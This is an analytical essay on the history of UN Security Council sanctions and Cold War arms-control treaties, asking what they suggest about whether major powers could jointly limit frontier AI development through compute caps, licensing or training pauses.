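# UN sanctions before and after the Cold War, and what they predict about joint great-power limits on AI

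## The Council's powers and how its sanctions are counted

UN member states have given the Security Council primary responsibility for international peace and security. It alone can oblige all of them to impose sanctions, which are measures short of armed force, such as trade and arms embargoes, asset freezes and travel bans. From 1945 until the middle of 1990 the Council imposed mandatory sanctions on only two targets, Southern Rhodesia and South Africa. By the end of 1999 it had imposed them on twelve more. The great powers that can block the Council's decisions behaved differently in the second period, although its voting rule was the same.

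That turnaround bears on whether the United States, China and other major powers, which now agree on little, could jointly restrict the development of the most powerful AI systems. Governments that had obstructed each other for four decades began to vote together within a few years, which seems encouraging. But this record may be a poor guide to joint limits on advanced AI, because every one of those sanctions votes restricted somebody else, while AI limits would fall largely on the powers that agreed to them.

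Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A small number of companies, most of them American or Chinese, build these systems by running huge numbers of specialised chips for weeks or months, a process called training. Governments could cap computing power, for instance by limiting the calculations used to train one model or the number of advanced chips in one data centre. They could also require developers to get a licence before training or releasing a system above some threshold, or agree to a pause on training anything more powerful than existing systems. Rules that applied only to countries and groups without frontier systems would be a third-party restriction, a limit that the major powers place on others. If the rules also bound developers in the United States and China, they would be a mutual restriction, which the major powers accept for themselves.

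### Votes, vetoes and Chapter VII

The Council has fifteen members. Five are permanent (the "permanent five" or P5): the United States, Britain, France, China and Russia, which took over the Soviet Union's seat in 1991. The UN General Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms. The UN's *Vote and Majority Required* sets out the voting rule in Article 27 of the UN Charter. A decision needs nine votes in favour, and on anything other than procedure Article 27(3) requires these to include "the concurring votes of the permanent members". This gives each permanent member a veto, so its negative vote defeats a draft resolution even if the other fourteen members support it. The five also need the votes of at least four elected members to pass anything.

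Read literally, the phrase would require all five permanent members to vote yes. In practice, a permanent member that dislikes a text but does not want to block it can abstain, and the resolution still passes if it has nine votes. In 2020, resolution 2504 passed with only one permanent member in favour, the fourth time that four of them had abstained on a successful draft, according to *Five members belonging to the Non-Aligned Movement* on SCProcedure, a website about the Council's working methods. So the sponsor of a sanctions resolution needs to persuade a rival permanent member not to veto it, but does not need the rival's support.

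The second clause of Article 27(3) requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on peaceful settlement under Chapter VI of the Charter. There is no such duty under Chapter VII, which covers enforcement, so a permanent member can veto sanctions against itself. This matters a good deal for mutual restrictions. Permanent members have vetoed resolutions about their own actions. SCProcedure's *Vetoes of draft resolutions and proposed amendments* (2025) lists a Soviet veto in January 1980 on the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and an American veto in October 1983 on Grenada, which the United States had just invaded.

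*Security Council Action Under Chapter VII* (2008), by the research organisation Security Council Report, reproduces the main provisions of Chapter VII of the UN Charter. Under Article 39, the Council first determines that a "threat to the peace, breach of the peace, or act of aggression" exists. Article 41, the legal basis for sanctions, then allows it to choose measures that do not involve armed force. If the Council considers such measures inadequate, it can turn to military action under Article 42. Under Article 25, UN members agree to "accept and carry out" the Council's decisions, and Article 103 places that duty above their obligations under any other treaty.

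The Charter does not define a threat to the peace, so in effect a threat is whatever nine Council members, with no permanent member voting against, decide to treat as one. The UN's *Actions with Respect to Threats to the Peace* lists civil wars, terrorism and the spread of weapons of mass destruction among the Council's past findings, and no rule of law would prevent the Council from adding some use or form of AI. Article 2(7) bars the UN from intervening in matters essentially within a state's domestic jurisdiction, but makes an exception for enforcement under Chapter VII. Once the Council has found a threat to the peace, a government can no longer rely on Article 2(7) to argue that its treatment of its own citizens or companies is a purely domestic matter.

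The drafters of the Charter were reacting to the failures of the League of Nations. According to Security Council Report's *UN Sanctions* (2013), the League's Covenant provided for sanctions only in response to war between states, fixed their form in advance and did not centralise the decision to impose them. The Charter let the Security Council decide when to impose sanctions and what form they would take. This made sanctions far more flexible, but it also meant that any one of the five permanent members could block them.

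### How the count of two comes about

The Council can recommend an embargo or order one, and only an order is a mandatory sanction. States may lawfully keep selling arms if the Council "calls upon" or "urges" them to stop, but Article 25 of the UN Charter binds them if the Council "decides" that they shall stop. The difference is not always obvious, because a single resolution can contain both. In 2008, for example, the Council tightened mandatory sanctions on Iran, but in the same resolution only called on states to be vigilant about publicly funded support for trade with Iran.

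UN sanctions also differ from sanctions that governments impose on their own authority. National sanctions bind only the people and firms within one government's legal reach, and other countries may keep trading with the target. They do not need a Council vote, so no permanent member can veto them. They are also much more numerous. *Sanctions Straitjacket* (Shearer, 2000) mentions scores of measures by regional groupings and neighbouring states in the 1990s, in addition to the Council's own.

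Southern Rhodesia (now Zimbabwe) illustrates the line between voluntary and mandatory sanctions. The British colony's white minority government declared independence in November 1965. In resolution 217 (1965), the Security Council called upon all states "to do their utmost" to break economic relations with the colony, including through an oil embargo. It found that the "continuance in time" of the situation constituted a threat to the peace, but stopped short of finding that a threat already existed. The following April, it called on Britain to stop oil shipments to the colony through the port of Beira in Mozambique, by force if necessary, but still did not order a general embargo.

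On 16 December 1966, the Security Council adopted resolution 232, which determined that "the present situation" was a threat to international peace and security and cited Articles 39 and 41. The Council decided that all member states "shall prevent" imports of Rhodesian chrome, sugar, tobacco and other listed goods, as well as the supply of arms, aircraft and oil to the colony. It also reminded governments that refusal to comply would violate Article 25. The vote was eleven to none. France and the Soviet Union, either of which could have vetoed the text, abstained along with Bulgaria and Mali.

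Sources disagree about the date of these first sanctions. UN News' *Sanctions are 'effective' method to build global stability, Security Council told* (2014) and Shearer give 1966, while Security Council Report's *UN Security Council Sanctions* gives 1968. The wording of resolution 232 shows that 1966 is correct. The later date refers to resolution 253 of May 1968, in which the Council widened the sanctions, set up a committee to supervise them and used the words "acting under Chapter VII" in a resolution for the first time. The 1968 date is understandable, since diplomats usually number a sanctions regime after the resolution that created its committee, but the sanctions had already been legally binding for seventeen months.

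South Africa followed a similar path over a longer time. The Council's two resolutions of 1963 against the apartheid government were "only voluntary", in the words of the UN Sanctions Secretariat's *A Brief Overview of United Nations Applied Sanctions*. On 4 November 1977, the Council passed resolution 418 by fifteen votes to none, making the arms embargo mandatory. The resolution also barred states from helping South Africa to develop nuclear weapons. The Council never imposed general economic sanctions on the country.

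According to Security Council Report, the earlier voluntary measures had the same targets as these two cases, so including them would move the start back to 1963 without adding a country. The Council also used Chapter VII during the Cold War to order a ceasefire in Palestine in 1948 and to authorise the defence of South Korea in 1950, but neither step was a sanction.

### August 1990

Judging by the Council's votes, the change came before 1991, the year the Soviet Union dissolved and the date commonly given for it. Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990, and four days later Security Council resolution 661 (1990) banned nearly all trade with Iraq and the transfer of funds to it. According to the UN Security Council's voting record, thirteen members, including all five permanent members, voted in favour and none voted against. Cuba and Yemen abstained.

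The Soviet Union existed for sixteen months after the Council imposed sanctions on Iraq in August 1990. It was still a member in September 1991, when the Council unanimously imposed an arms embargo on Yugoslavia. Its disappearance therefore cannot explain the first two sanctions regimes of the post-Cold War period. The Soviet Union had cast its last veto years earlier, in February 1984.

After Iraq and Yugoslavia, the Council sanctioned Libya, Liberia, Somalia and parts of Cambodia in 1992, Haiti and parts of Angola in 1993, Rwanda in 1994, Sudan in 1996, Sierra Leone in 1997 and Afghanistan in 1999. Security Council Report quotes this list of twelve targets from *The Sanctions Decade*, by David Cortright and George Lopez. Counting the 1998 sanctions over Kosovo separately from the earlier ones on Yugoslavia, for example, would give a somewhat higher total.

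### The two periods in numbers

Erik Voeten's *Outside Options and the Logic of Security Council Action* (2001) probably gives the starkest comparison. He counts 279 vetoes on substantive issues from 1946 to 1990 and eight from 1990 to 1998. Chapter VII resolutions rose from 22 before 1990 to 145 between 1990 and 1998. The table sets his figures beside totals from SCProcedure's list of vetoes, which can be cut off at 31 May 1990, the date of the last veto before the invasion of Kuwait.

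| Measure | Earlier period | Later period |
|---|---|---|
| Vetoes (Voeten) | 279 (1946–1990) | 8 (1990–1998) |
| Vetoes cast in public meetings (SCProcedure) | 234 (1946–May 1990) | 6 (June 1990–1998) |
| The same, without votes on UN membership | 175 | 6 |
| Proposals defeated by public vetoes (SCProcedure) | 194 | 6 |
| Chapter VII resolutions (Voeten) | 22 (before 1990) | 145 (1990–1998) |
| Targets of new mandatory sanctions | 2 (1945–July 1990) | 12 (August 1990–1999) |

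Voeten's count of 279 vetoes is 45 higher than the public record. The same figure appears in *An Agenda for Peace*, the 1992 report of UN Secretary-General Boutros Boutros-Ghali, for the period up to 31 May 1990. Most of the gap probably comes from the selection of Secretaries-General, on which the Council votes behind closed doors. Global Policy Forum, a group that monitored the UN, counted 43 vetoes of candidates for the post, and public lists omit nearly all of them. Voeten's second total, eight vetoes for 1990 to 1998, matches the public record only if it includes two American vetoes from January and May 1990. The 279 already covers those months, so his two totals seem to overlap by two.

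Counts also differ depending on whether they measure vetoes cast or drafts defeated. On 31 October 1977, France, the United Kingdom and the United States all voted against the same three drafts on South Africa, so nine vetoes defeated three drafts. The UK government's *Vetoed Draft Resolutions in the United Nations Security Council 1946-2015* (2015) numbers each defeated text once and keeps a separate tally of vetoes for each permanent member. It lists 223 defeated texts and 269 vetoes up to September 2015. SCProcedure's figures for that date are identical if we exclude the two votes on Secretaries-General that it includes in its numbering. Some of these "texts" are single paragraphs or amendments. One draft on Nicaragua in May 1985 accounts for three entries because the United States vetoed three of its paragraphs separately.

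Membership votes make a larger difference. Of the 234 public vetoes up to May 1990, 59 blocked states from joining the UN, most of them in the first decade, when the Soviet Union and the Western powers kept out each other's candidates. These votes had little to do with sanctions or the use of force. Even the UN's own list, the Dag Hammarskjöld Library's *Security Council* veto list, is not a reliable basis for a total here, because it omits the meeting of 13 December 1955, at which the Soviet Union vetoed the applications of Spain, Laos, Japan and Cambodia, among others.

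Even allowing for this, public vetoes fell sharply, from about 5.3 a year before June 1990 to 0.7 a year between then and the end of 1998. Without the membership votes, the earlier rate is 3.9. The drop is between fivefold and eightfold, depending on the method.

The rise in Chapter VII resolutions is harder to interpret. No resolution named Chapter VII before 1968, so any count for the early decades depends on judging which texts relied on it. In the 1990s, one crisis could produce several resolutions. The Council imposed sanctions on Haiti in June 1993, suspended them in August and reimposed them in October, which took three resolutions for one target. It also used Chapter VII to set up war crimes tribunals and to authorise force. The number of new targets is therefore the better measure of how often the permanent members agreed to sanction somebody new, and it rose from about one every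 twenty-two years to more than one a year.

Veto counts also miss some of the conflict among permanent members. A permanent member's negative vote is a veto only if the draft otherwise has enough votes to pass, which meant seven of eleven until 1965 and has meant nine of fifteen since the Council's enlargement in 1966. In the first decade, the Western powers usually had the votes to defeat a draft without a veto, which is partly why the Soviet Union vetoed 75 of the 77 proposals that vetoes defeated in those years. Veto lists also omit anticipated vetoes, where sponsors drop or dilute a draft because they expect a veto. A year without vetoes may mean that the five permanent members agreed, or that nobody tested whether they did. Sanctions that passed are less ambiguous evidence, because every permanent member could have vetoed them and chose not to.

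## 1946 to 1986: why only two targets were sanctioned

No permanent member vetoed a draft ordering sanctions until March 1970. Of the 108 earlier failed texts summarised in the UK government's table of vetoes, the closest to sanctions was a June 1946 text on Franco's Spain, which would only have recommended encouraging UN members to break off diplomatic relations. Between 1970 and 1988, by a count from the same summaries, permanent members vetoed seventeen drafts that would have ordered sanctions. The Soviet Union vetoed one, and Western powers vetoed the other sixteen.

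| Date | Drafts | Target and main measures | Vetoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1970 | 1 | South Africa and Portugal: the Rhodesia sanctions extended to them | UK, US |
| May 1973 | 1 | South Africa, Mozambique and Angola: sanctions for trading with Rhodesia | UK, US |
| June 1975, October 1976 | 2 | South Africa: arms embargo, over its occupation of Namibia | France, UK, US |
| October 1977 | 1 | South Africa: arms embargo and an end to nuclear co-operation | France, UK, US |
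| January 1980 | 1 | Iran: economic sanctions | Soviet Union |
| April 1981 | 4 | South Africa: trade, oil, arms and diplomatic ties | France, UK, US |
| August 1982 | 1 | Israel: halt to military aid | US |
| November 1985 to March 1988 | 6 | South Africa: mostly economic sanctions | UK, US |

This doesn't fit the common view that Moscow paralysed the Council, but the table covers only drafts that reached a vote, and many possible sanctions never did.

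### Three ways to block sanctions

Permanent members used the veto most clearly to protect their own military actions. On 30 October 1956 Britain and France vetoed two calls for a ceasefire between Israel and Egypt, in a war they were about to join. Five days later the Soviet Union vetoed a call for its troops to leave Hungary, and in 1968 it vetoed a similar text on Czechoslovakia. None of these drafts proposed sanctions. Governments had little reason to ask for an embargo when even a request for withdrawal would be vetoed.

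A permanent member could also use its veto to protect an ally or client. In December 1971 the Soviet Union vetoed three draft resolutions that would have halted India's advance into East Pakistan, now Bangladesh. In August 1982, two months after Israel invaded Lebanon, eleven Council members voted to make states withhold military aid from Israel until it withdrew, and the United States vetoed the draft.

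An anticipated veto affects a draft before the vote, when its sponsors consult the permanent members privately. If they learn that one member will vote against the draft, they can shelve it, weaken it until the objector will tolerate it, or force a vote and make the objector veto it in public. Recorded vetoes therefore over-represent drafts whose sponsors wanted a public defeat, or at least didn't mind one.

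Jordan's drafts on the Golan Heights, which Israel had captured from Syria and then annexed in December 1981, show how sanctions could be removed from a draft resolution before the vote. Jordan's first draft called for military, economic and diplomatic sanctions on Israel. According to a news report kept by the Center for Online Judaic Studies, that draft never came to a vote, and a softer one replaced it, under which states "should consider applying" measures against the annexation. The United States still vetoed the softer draft in January 1982. Fear of a veto may not have been the only reason for the change. Even the softer draft got only the minimum nine votes, so the first might have failed without a veto.

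Sponsors also softened drafts when they knew a veto was coming. In January 1980 Bangladesh, Niger, the Philippines and Zambia submitted a draft on the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan that referred only to "foreign troops". According to NZPA-Reuter's *Russians likely to veto U.N. action on Iran, Afghanistan*, the United States and Britain had wanted it to name the Soviet Union but settled for the compromise. The Soviet Union vetoed the draft on 7 January.

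The war in Vietnam is probably the largest gap in the record. The UK government's list contains no vetoed draft on the American war there. Vietnam appears in it repeatedly, but mostly in votes on UN membership, which the Soviet Union denied to the Saigon government in the 1950s and the United States denied to both Vietnamese states in 1975. The most likely reason for the gap is that the United States was certain to veto any draft against it, so proposing one could only have served as a protest. The absence of vetoed drafts can't confirm this, because the list also contains none on the war between Iraq and Iran that began in 1980, in which no permanent member was a belligerent.

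### Iran, January 1980

The only Soviet veto of sanctions arose from the Tehran hostage crisis. In November 1979 militants seized the US embassy there and held its staff. On 4 December the Council unanimously called for their release. On 31 December it voted eleven to none, with four abstentions, to set a deadline of 7 January and to meet again to adopt sanctions if Iran failed to comply (The Christian Science Monitor, *Security Council sets Jan. 7 as deadline for freeing hostages*, 1980). The Soviet Union could have vetoed that resolution but did not.

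On 13 January 1980, ten members of the Security Council voted for sanctions on Iran, but the Soviet Union vetoed them, and East Germany also voted against. In the verbatim record, the UN Security Council's *2191st Meeting* (1980), the Soviet ambassador, Oleg Troyanovsky, agreed that Iran had broken international law by holding diplomats. But he argued that this was a bilateral dispute outside Chapter VII, and that sanctions would themselves threaten peace. Mexico, which abstained, doubted that hostage-taking alone was a threat to peace. It added that economic sanctions generally failed, citing Cuba, Rhodesia and Abyssinia, and that these might strengthen the hardliners in Tehran.

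Soviet legal objections may not have decided the vote. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, later told the White House counsel, Lloyd Cutler, that Moscow had planned to abstain but changed its mind when the United States strongly condemned the invasion of Afghanistan shortly before the vote. The US State Department's *Editorial Note*, part of its documentary history of the crisis, cites Cutler's memorandum of June 1980 for this account. Dobrynin's explanation is self-serving and reported second-hand, but it fits the Soviet decision to let the December resolution through. The American ambassador to the UN, Donald McHenry, thought instead that Moscow wanted to distract attention from Afghanistan and win favour in Iran. On either account, the Soviet Union blocked the sanctions because of its quarrel with the United States over Afghanistan, not to protect an ally, since Iran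 was not one.

The veto hurt the United States less than it might seem. McHenry told the Council that his government had already taken measures like those in the draft, and the next day an American envoy was in Europe to discuss them with allies. The United States therefore had an outside option, a course it could take without the Council's agreement. The veto also put Soviet opposition on public record. The Christian Science Monitor's *UN vote on Iran may backfire on US* reported that American diplomats considered the result a moral victory, but that many diplomats whose governments had voted with them privately thought insisting on the vote was a serious mistake.

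### Southern Rhodesia: sanctions at Britain's request

In September 1963 Britain vetoed a draft Security Council resolution that invited it not to hand further powers to its colony of Southern Rhodesia before the colony had a fully representative government. Ian Smith's white minority government declared independence on 11 November 1965. This changed Britain's position on the Council's involvement, because Smith's government was now in rebellion against Britain.

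The General Assembly condemned the declaration within hours, by 107 votes to two, with South Africa and Portugal against. The Security Council condemned it the next day by ten votes to none, according to the United Nations University's *Southern Rhodesia (1967–1979)* (2024). A year of voluntary measures and the blockade of oil shipments through Beira failed to force Smith from power. In December 1966 Britain asked for mandatory sanctions and sponsored the text that became resolution 232.

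Britain wanted the sanctions on Rhodesia to be limited. African governments, above all Zambia's, opposed this in the negotiation. Zambia's foreign minister, Simon Kapwepwe, argued for comprehensive sanctions and for cutting off the oil that reached Rhodesia through South Africa. George Brown, speaking for Britain, defended Britain's trade with South Africa (Carisch, Rickard-Martin and Meister, *The Evolution of UN Sanctions*, 2017). South Africa was then Britain's fourth-largest customer and its main supplier of gold.

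The vote was eleven to none, with four countries abstaining for opposite reasons. Time's *United Nations*, a report written just after the vote, explains that France abstained because its president, Charles de Gaulle, considered Rhodesia a British problem outside the UN's jurisdiction. The Soviet Union, Bulgaria and Mali abstained because they thought the sanctions too weak. The Soviet Union gave up little by taking this position. Siding with the African critics earned it goodwill in Africa, while a veto would have blocked the only sanctions on offer.

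The Council left each government to police its own trade, and members voted down an amendment to penalise countries that ignored the embargo. South Africa, which supplied most of Rhodesia's oil and was its main trading partner, soon announced that it would not comply. Portugal, which ruled neighbouring Mozambique, also kept supporting Smith. At a UN seminar in Zambia in 1967, speakers blamed South Africa, Portugal, Britain and the United States for the weak results, and pointed to growing trade with other Western countries and Japan. That November, the Assembly declared that the existing sanctions would not end the rebellion and asked for comprehensive ones backed by force.

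In May 1968 the Council widened the embargo on Rhodesia through resolution 253 but did not authorize force. South Africa and Portugal were breaking the embargo, and in November the Assembly urged the Council to extend sanctions to them. A draft resolution to do so, which also condemned Britain for refusing to use force, came to a vote on 17 March 1970. Britain vetoed it, and so did the United States, which had never used its veto in public before. The same month the Council passed resolution 277, which condemned South Africa and Portugal but imposed no sanctions on them. In 1973 Britain and the United States vetoed a second attempt to extend the sanctions.

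Permanent members were therefore willing to punish Smith, whose government no state had recognised, but not the trading partners who kept it in power. The sanctions lasted until 21 December 1979, when a negotiated end to the rebellion was near.

### South Africa: the shield and the exception

South Africa was a harder target because it was a UN member and the three Western permanent members had investments and trade there. The Council first deplored its racial policies in April 1960, after the police shootings at Sharpeville, and called for a voluntary arms embargo in 1963. The United States observed that embargo from the start, but Andrew Young, its ambassador to the UN, admitted in 1977 that neither the American embargo nor the UN's had stopped the flow of arms.

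From 1974 France, Britain and the United States jointly vetoed draft resolutions on South Africa. They blocked its expulsion from the UN in October 1974. In June 1975 and October 1976 they vetoed drafts that would have imposed a mandatory arms embargo over its occupation of Namibia. Each of the three drafts received ten votes in favour.

Several events then made it more awkward to protect South Africa's government. Mozambique and Angola became independent under radical black governments, and on 16 June 1976 a march by 10,000 black schoolchildren in Soweto began a new phase of the struggle against apartheid. Jimmy Carter became US president in January 1977. He had campaigned on human rights and owed his election partly to black voters, and he sent Andrew Young, a veteran of the civil rights movement, to the UN. In August the Soviet Union told Washington that it had found a South African nuclear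 test site in the Kalahari Desert. Steve Biko, a leading black activist, died in police custody in September. On 19 October the government banned opposition groups and critics.

The Security Council's African members, Benin, Libya and Mauritius, introduced four draft resolutions on 29 March 1977. The expectation of a veto kept the drafts from a vote for seven months while African and Western governments negotiated. On Friday 28 October the United States told African delegations how it would vote if all four came up, but the sponsors still insisted on a vote the following Monday.

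The UN Security Council's *2045th Meeting* (1977) records the votes on four draft resolutions about South Africa. All fifteen members supported the first, which condemned the crackdown. The other three each received ten votes but failed because the three Western permanent members voted against them, along with Canada and West Germany. One would have had the Council consider further action under Chapter VII if South Africa did not comply with earlier resolutions. Another would have ordered an end to arms sales and to co-operation in nuclear development, and the last would have called on governments to stop investment and loans.

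Young had announced earlier in the meeting that his government would support a mandatory arms embargo, so the principle was no longer in dispute. He objected to who would bear the cost of the other measures. He complained that "people write laws for other people that do not apply to themselves", and said the African drafts were written for the West and would not affect a single African country. He offered to write laws for OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel, since these would cost the United States nothing. Libya's ambassador, Mansur Kikhia, replied that he would gladly vote for them if they covered the American companies that marketed the oil.

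South Africa was the formal target, but a ban on loans and investment would have worked by restricting Western banks and companies. For Western governments, supporting it was therefore close to restricting themselves. They resisted the draft resolutions roughly in proportion to how much of the restriction fell on their own economies.

The Council took four days to reach a compromise. After the vetoes, India's ambassador, Rikhi Jaipal, who held the Council's presidency that month, suspended the meeting and circulated a text limited to an arms embargo. Canada and West Germany then submitted a version of it. Mauritius complained that they had "hijacked and somewhat disfigured" Jaipal's draft, and the African members asked for time. By 4 November the Canadian and West German text had been dropped, and all fifteen members voted for a revised one, resolution 418.

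Resolution 418, the 1977 arms embargo on South Africa, was narrower than the arms draft that the Western powers had just vetoed. The draft covered co-operation in nuclear development, while the resolution covered only nuclear weapons. The resolution told states to stop supplying arms but only called on them to review existing contracts and manufacturing licences. In the UN Security Council's *2046th Meeting* (1977), the British ambassador, Ivor Richard, said he was not sure what the ban on "related matériel" meant. The American ambassador, Andrew Young, said he hoped the resolution would not lead to increasing sanctions.

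The arms embargo on South Africa also required little sacrifice from the countries imposing it. South Africa was "virtually self-sufficient in arms production", according to Time's *But the short-term effect may be to rally whites behind Vorster*. For the United States, the embargo turned a fourteen-year-old policy into a legal duty. Zavelo, in *In Transition*, a 2015 thesis based on American and South African archives, argues that Carter went no further because he needed Pretoria's help to settle the war in Rhodesia. Carter also feared that if he cut nuclear ties, he would lose any chance of persuading South Africa to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

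Carisch and colleagues leave open whether apartheid or the nuclear programme persuaded the Western powers to support sanctions. The apartheid government's crackdown seems to explain the timing better, since Young gave it as the reason and the debate began within days of it. The nuclear programme made South Africa more alarming but also gave Washington a motive to keep co-operating with it.

### Why two and not more

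In both cases the permanent members were no longer willing to use a veto to protect the target, at least from the measures proposed. Britain wanted Smith's government gone. By 1977 the Western powers were unwilling to keep defending arms sales to South Africa, but they still defended trade and investment. They vetoed four more draft resolutions on one day in April 1981, and Britain and the United States continued to cast vetoes after France began to abstain in 1985.

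The other common factor was steady pressure from newly independent states. Non-aligned countries, which belonged to neither Cold War bloc, were the main force behind the Council's enlargement in 1966, and the first vetoed sanctions drafts came four years later. In 1977 the sponsors spoke for all 49 states of the African Group. By reintroducing drafts year after year, they made Western governments defend South Africa in public, which a single defeated draft would not have done.

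Pressure alone was not enough to get sanctions adopted. The African campaign demanded both an arms embargo and economic sanctions against the same target. The Council adopted the arms embargo, which required little sacrifice from the Western powers, but never adopted the economic sanctions, which would have required a good deal.

Superpower rivalry is the usual explanation for the low count, but it is only a partial one. It explains the Iran veto, and probably why many other sanctions were never proposed, since most wars of the period involved an ally of one side or the other. It also gave Western governments some of their reason to value South Africa, which was anti-communist. But rivalry can't explain why three Western allies cast most of the vetoes on sanctions, against drafts from African governments rather than Moscow. The Soviet Union supported those drafts and had little to lose by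 them.

Governments on all sides seem to have invoked sovereignty when it suited them, so the principle explains less than their speeches suggest. France objected to the Rhodesia sanctions on jurisdictional grounds in 1966 but still let them pass. The Soviet Union called the Iran hostage crisis a bilateral matter after years of demanding sanctions over how South Africa treated its own population. East Germany pointed out in the same debate that Western powers had vetoed sanctions over Namibia.

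Concern for sovereignty mattered indirectly, by limiting which sanctions the non-aligned majority asked for. Nearly all of them agreed on one exception, white minority rule. Mexico warned in 1980 that sanctions on Iran would set a precedent for sanctioning developing countries in the middle of a revolution, when armed factions often harmed foreigners. Many governments that wanted sanctions on South Africa did not want to create a tool that the Council might later use on them. Few supported the broad reading of a "threat to the peace" that became common in the 1990s.

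That supports the third explanation, that there was little demand for sanctions. The absence of vetoed sanctions drafts before 1970 also suggests this, as do Mexico's doubts about whether sanctions worked and the American readiness to act alone against Iran. But a government that expects a veto may never propose sanctions, which from the outside looks the same as a lack of interest.

Two cases can't settle how much weight each explanation deserves. They come from one region and concern one issue, and they overlapped, since South Africa was the main route around the Rhodesia embargo. In both, pressure was strong and sanctions required little sacrifice from the permanent members, so the cases don't show whether the Council would have acted without the pressure. Neither case required a permanent member to accept limits on its own forces or weapons. The Council voted on a plan of that kind, for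 international control of atomic energy, in June 1948, and the Soviet Union vetoed it.

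## 1946 to 1987: arms limits the superpowers agreed outside the Council

The atomic energy plan that the Soviet Union vetoed in June 1948 had begun as an American proposal two years earlier, when only the United States had atomic bombs. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed American wartime science, expected the American and British lead to last three or four years at most. According to *The Manhattan Project*, an online history, they thought only international agreement could protect against an arms race in bigger bombs. A State Department report of March 1946, largely the work of the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, included their view. On 14 June 1946 Bernard Baruch, a veteran adviser to presidents, presented the UN Atomic Energy Commission with a plan developed from the report.

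In his speech *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch called for an International Atomic Development Authority that would control the world's uranium and thorium, own or manage every activity that could lead to a bomb, and license and inspect all other atomic activities. This would have made inspection simpler because only the Authority could lawfully run dangerous plants, so any such plant in national hands would be proof of a violation.

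Baruch also wanted penalties fixed in advance and applied immediately. He therefore asked for an exception to the Security Council veto for atomic energy alone: "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements." He argued that there would be no time for debate, because a government that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months.

Under Baruch's plan, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the control system was working. The Soviet ambassador, Andrei Gromyko, replied five days later with the opposite order. A telegram from Walter Bedell Smith, the American ambassador in Moscow, quotes Gromyko's proposal for an agreement to ban the production and use of atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks. Baruch's order would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory while the United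 States still had the bomb, whereas Gromyko's would have required the United States to disarm before anyone could check what Soviet scientists were doing.

Gromyko also objected that removing the veto would violate the Charter. On 30 December 1946 the Commission adopted its report by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss 1946, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*).

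The Baruch Plan would probably have failed even without the quarrel over the veto. Soviet documents in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* collection show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the talks closely without necessarily believing that agreement was possible or even desirable. The Soviet Union was building its own bomb, which it tested in 1949, and the plan would have stopped that work while the country was still behind. A different voting rule also wouldn't have made it much easier to punish a great power, because in the last resort that meant war.

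### What the superpowers did agree

Later agreements were far less ambitious. None created a world authority or automatic punishment, and each let a party withdraw if it decided that extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests.

| Agreement | Whom it restricted | How parties checked compliance | What a party could do about cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | All parties: no nuclear tests in the air, in space or under water | Their own instruments | Withdraw on three months' notice |
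| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Mainly states without nuclear weapons | International inspections in those states | Take the case to the Security Council, or withdraw on three months' notice |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | All parties: no biological weapons | No inspections | Complain to the Security Council, or withdraw on three months' notice |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, 1972 | United States and Soviet Union: missile defences | Satellites and other national means | Raise it in a joint commission, or withdraw on six months' notice |
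| SALT I interim agreement, 1972 | United States and Soviet Union: launchers for long-range missiles | Satellites and other national means | Raise it in a joint commission, or withdraw on six months' notice |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, 1987 | United States and Soviet Union: no ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Satellites, exchanges of data and on-site inspections | Raise it in a joint commission, or withdraw on six months' notice |

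So the rivals could coordinate even when the Council was deadlocked. They signed the first of these treaties less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis and negotiated the next while American troops were fighting in Vietnam. They worked in direct talks and in a disarmament committee in Geneva, where no outside majority could force a vote. Only two of the treaties relied on the Council for enforcement, and a permanent member accused of cheating could veto any Council action against itself. Between the superpowers, the real penalty for cheating was that the other side would start arming again.

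Disagreement over inspection narrowed the test ban. The United States and Britain wanted inspectors on Soviet soil because seismometers could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. According to Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019), Moscow considered compulsory inspections a form of espionage. By the early 1960s both sides accepted a few inspections in principle but could not agree on how many. They therefore banned only the tests that each could detect from outside the other's territory, and went on testing underground.

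The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspections, and the Soviet Union went on to violate it with an enormous secret programme. Coe and Vaynman note that even after that programme came to light, the United States rejected routine inspections in the 1990s, primarily to protect its own biological defence work.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) restricted its two main drafters, the United States and the Soviet Union, the least. A country that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 could keep its weapons but not pass them on. Every other party promised never to acquire them and accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return, according to *The Nuclear Club*, a history of the treaty, these states kept a right to peaceful nuclear technology, and the nuclear powers promised to work towards reducing and eventually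 eliminating their arsenals. The five nuclear powers have also been the Council's five permanent members since 1971, when the People's Republic of China took over China's seat. France and China did not join the treaty until 1992.

The superpowers had cooperated like this before. In the 1950s they had worked together to create the IAEA and its safeguards, according to the Watson Institute's *Rival Hierarchies and the Origins of Nuclear Technology Sharing* (2019). In August 1967 they submitted identical drafts of the NPT in Geneva.

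Historians have become sceptical of diplomats' usual description of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a grand bargain, in which most countries gave up the bomb in exchange for civilian nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament. *Forum, No. 8* (Gavin, Gheorghe and colleagues, 2015), a review of recent research, discusses Dane Swango's argument that the technology was a weak inducement, because the United States was already sharing it, did not make it conditional on joining, and worried most about countries advanced enough not to need it. Gavin adds that the superpowers acted out of a shared national interest in keeping the bomb from friends as well as enemies, and may never have taken the promise of disarmament very seriously.

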